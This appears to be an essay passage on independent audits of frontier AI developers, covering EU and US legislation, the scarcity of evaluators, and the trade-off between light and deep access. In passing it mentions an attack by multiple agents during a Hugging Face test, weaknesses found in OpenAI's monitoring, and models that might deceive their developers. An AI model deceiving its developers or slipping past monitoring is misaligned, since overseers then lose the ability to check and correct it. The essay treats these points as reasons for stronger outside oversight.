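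Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the AI Act is binding. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, demand access to the model or its source code, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Nonprofits can't invoke these powers on their own behalf.

American rules have mostly left decisions about access to the companies. The June order expressly rules out compulsory licensing or clearance of new models, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The one-page White House Accord gives no instructions for conducting an evaluation, so a company could claim to comply whether its review was thorough or superficial.

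Two California bills from 2025 were meant to build up the auditing profession. SB 813, as introduced, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and given developers whose models passed some protection from lawsuits, which would have been a legal reason to accept scrutiny. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register could make auditors more trustworthy, but it doesn't require developers to give them access.

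Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July 2026. According to the bill-tracking service PRIA, its main requirements are annual third-party audits, a public safety framework and prompt incident reports. The government would license the auditors, apply conflict-of-interest rules and monitor whether there were enough auditors. Nat Purser of the auditing organisation AVERI called it the "strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement published by Capitol Releases, although AVERI has an interest in laws that require audits.

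As introduced, the bill would also stop states from adding their own audit rules. According to Trahan's office, it would move the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If it passed soon, Illinois's audits might never begin.

Trahan has since changed her position on this. On 19 November she published an outline of a revised bill that would displace only weaker state laws, but she had not released the new text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). According to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), the revision would also add audits of AI systems that help build their successors, and Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. In September Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in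 November and perhaps a floor vote in December. Democrats won majorities in both chambers and take control in January, but the bill would still normally need President Trump's signature.

The American AI Security Act would require more disclosure. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency their models and information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days to review them, which could be extended by another 30, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the company could release the model, which would help address companies' fear of indefinite delay. But the review would cover only threats such as hacking and weapons, so it might not reveal whether a model deceives its developer.

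Laws that cover only products can also miss dangers. The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill, would apply to systems that a company offers to others and would exclude incidents in structured testing. The Hugging Face attack began in a test with an unreleased model, so it might fall outside the bill for both reasons. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary also restrict a model's internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

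### The shortage of evaluators

Even if every company agreed to deep access, there would not be enough people to use it. METR had around 35 employees before its recent fundraising, according to Business Standard, and its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said that talent was a bigger problem than money. METR was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. The roughly $71 million it has since raised in commitments would pay 35 people that top salary for about four years, ignoring other costs.

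METR's team at Anthropic had six people. A team that size at each of the five major American developers would take 30 people, or most of METR's staff at that time. A rule against working at two companies at once would worsen the shortage of evaluators, because METR could not easily move a specialist to another company when a problem came up there. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also lists "cool off periods" among its protocols. If these restrict where evaluators can work afterwards, they may protect secrets but also make the job less attractive.

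AI can do some of the reading, but the Hugging Face investigators could not fully rely on its analyses. Government institutes can add staff and security clearances, but they publish less.

The shortage of qualified evaluators limits what a legal requirement can achieve. Under the EU's code, a company that searches properly and finds no qualified evaluator can go ahead without one. If a legislature required annual audits before there were enough skilled auditors, companies might hire whoever was available and satisfy the law with a weak audit.

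### A little access everywhere or deep access at one company

Because evaluators are scarce, deep work at one company leaves them less time for others. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI will take six people four months, or roughly 500 person-days. METR and Redwood's test of OpenAI's monitoring took two people three weeks, or about 30 person-days. With the effort its pilot requires, Apollo could run about 17 tests of that size, if it had the right people and the companies gave them access.

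Invented numbers allow a rough comparison of the two approaches. Suppose each of five companies has a 10% chance of having a serious hidden problem. Evaluators can either run a light test that catches 20% of such problems at all five companies, or a deep investigation that catches 80% at one. In 100 repetitions, the light tests would find ten problems on average and the deep investigation eight. If the problems concerned internal use and the light tests caught only 5% of them, the light tests would find two or three. If the company that agreed to the deep investigation was also half as likely as the others to have a problem, the investigation would find four.

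This last assumption is plausible, because a company with something to hide has more reason to refuse. The public learns very little from deep access at Anthropic about a company that gives outsiders no access. So for dangers that testers can find through an interface, such as help with weapons, it makes more sense to press every developer for a model with its safeguards off and enough days to test it. A law could require this of all developers without singling anyone out, and no company would fall behind a rival by agreeing.

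Light tests at every company would mostly produce uninformative results about hidden training problems or misbehaviour inside a company. One deep investigation is probably worth more, partly because other companies can learn from it, for example by checking for the weaknesses that evaluators found in OpenAI's monitoring. A good agreement at one company also gives evaluators terms to ask for at others. Such a precedent helps in negotiations but doesn't decide them. Critics could compare OpenAI's November terms with Anthropic's, but OpenAI still offered less.

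It makes sense for evaluators to seek limited access at every company and deeper access at a few. A short test and a few written answers about training take little staff time on either side, so they could be the minimum everywhere. Evaluators could save their embedded teams for companies that accept strong publication rights, and choose among those companies by how capable and widely used their internal models are.

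### Whether weak access gives companies unearned credit

A company gets some credit as soon as it announces an evaluation, months before anyone knows the result. It can also benefit from a trusted evaluator's reputation even when the evaluator had too little access to conclude much. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that OpenAI's assessments can't be truly independent while OpenAI has the final say on much of what they cover and sets different terms for each assessor. It also objects to OpenAI and the evaluators calling the assessments "collaborations".

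This is a fair objection to the word "independent", but some limited access is still worth accepting. Limited access brought both OpenAI and Anthropic more discomfort than credit. The first visit to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack was planned to last only two days. If METR and Redwood had insisted on complete access from the start, the public might never have learned how many agents took part. METR's assessment of Anthropic has prompted calls for regulation despite its heavy redactions, according to NPR.

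The worry is stronger when a company can use the evaluation to argue against binding rules. In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and its allies called recent voluntary commitments a step forward but said they reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to." They asked for mandatory, independent audits. Voluntary access can support the case for a law requiring such audits by showing what audits find, but a company could also cite it as proof that no law is necessary.

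Evaluators can limit the credit a company gets by explaining at the outset the conditions they worked under. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that an essential part of the pilot is OpenAI's agreement to let Apollo publicly explain the limits of its work. But most people will see only the company's announcement, not the evaluator's account of those limits, so contracts could also govern what the company says. For example, a company could agree that whenever it cites the evaluators' work, it will state which models they tested and what they could not see. This would reveal almost no secrets and take almost no staff time, so a company that refused would presumably want more credit than the evaluation could justify.
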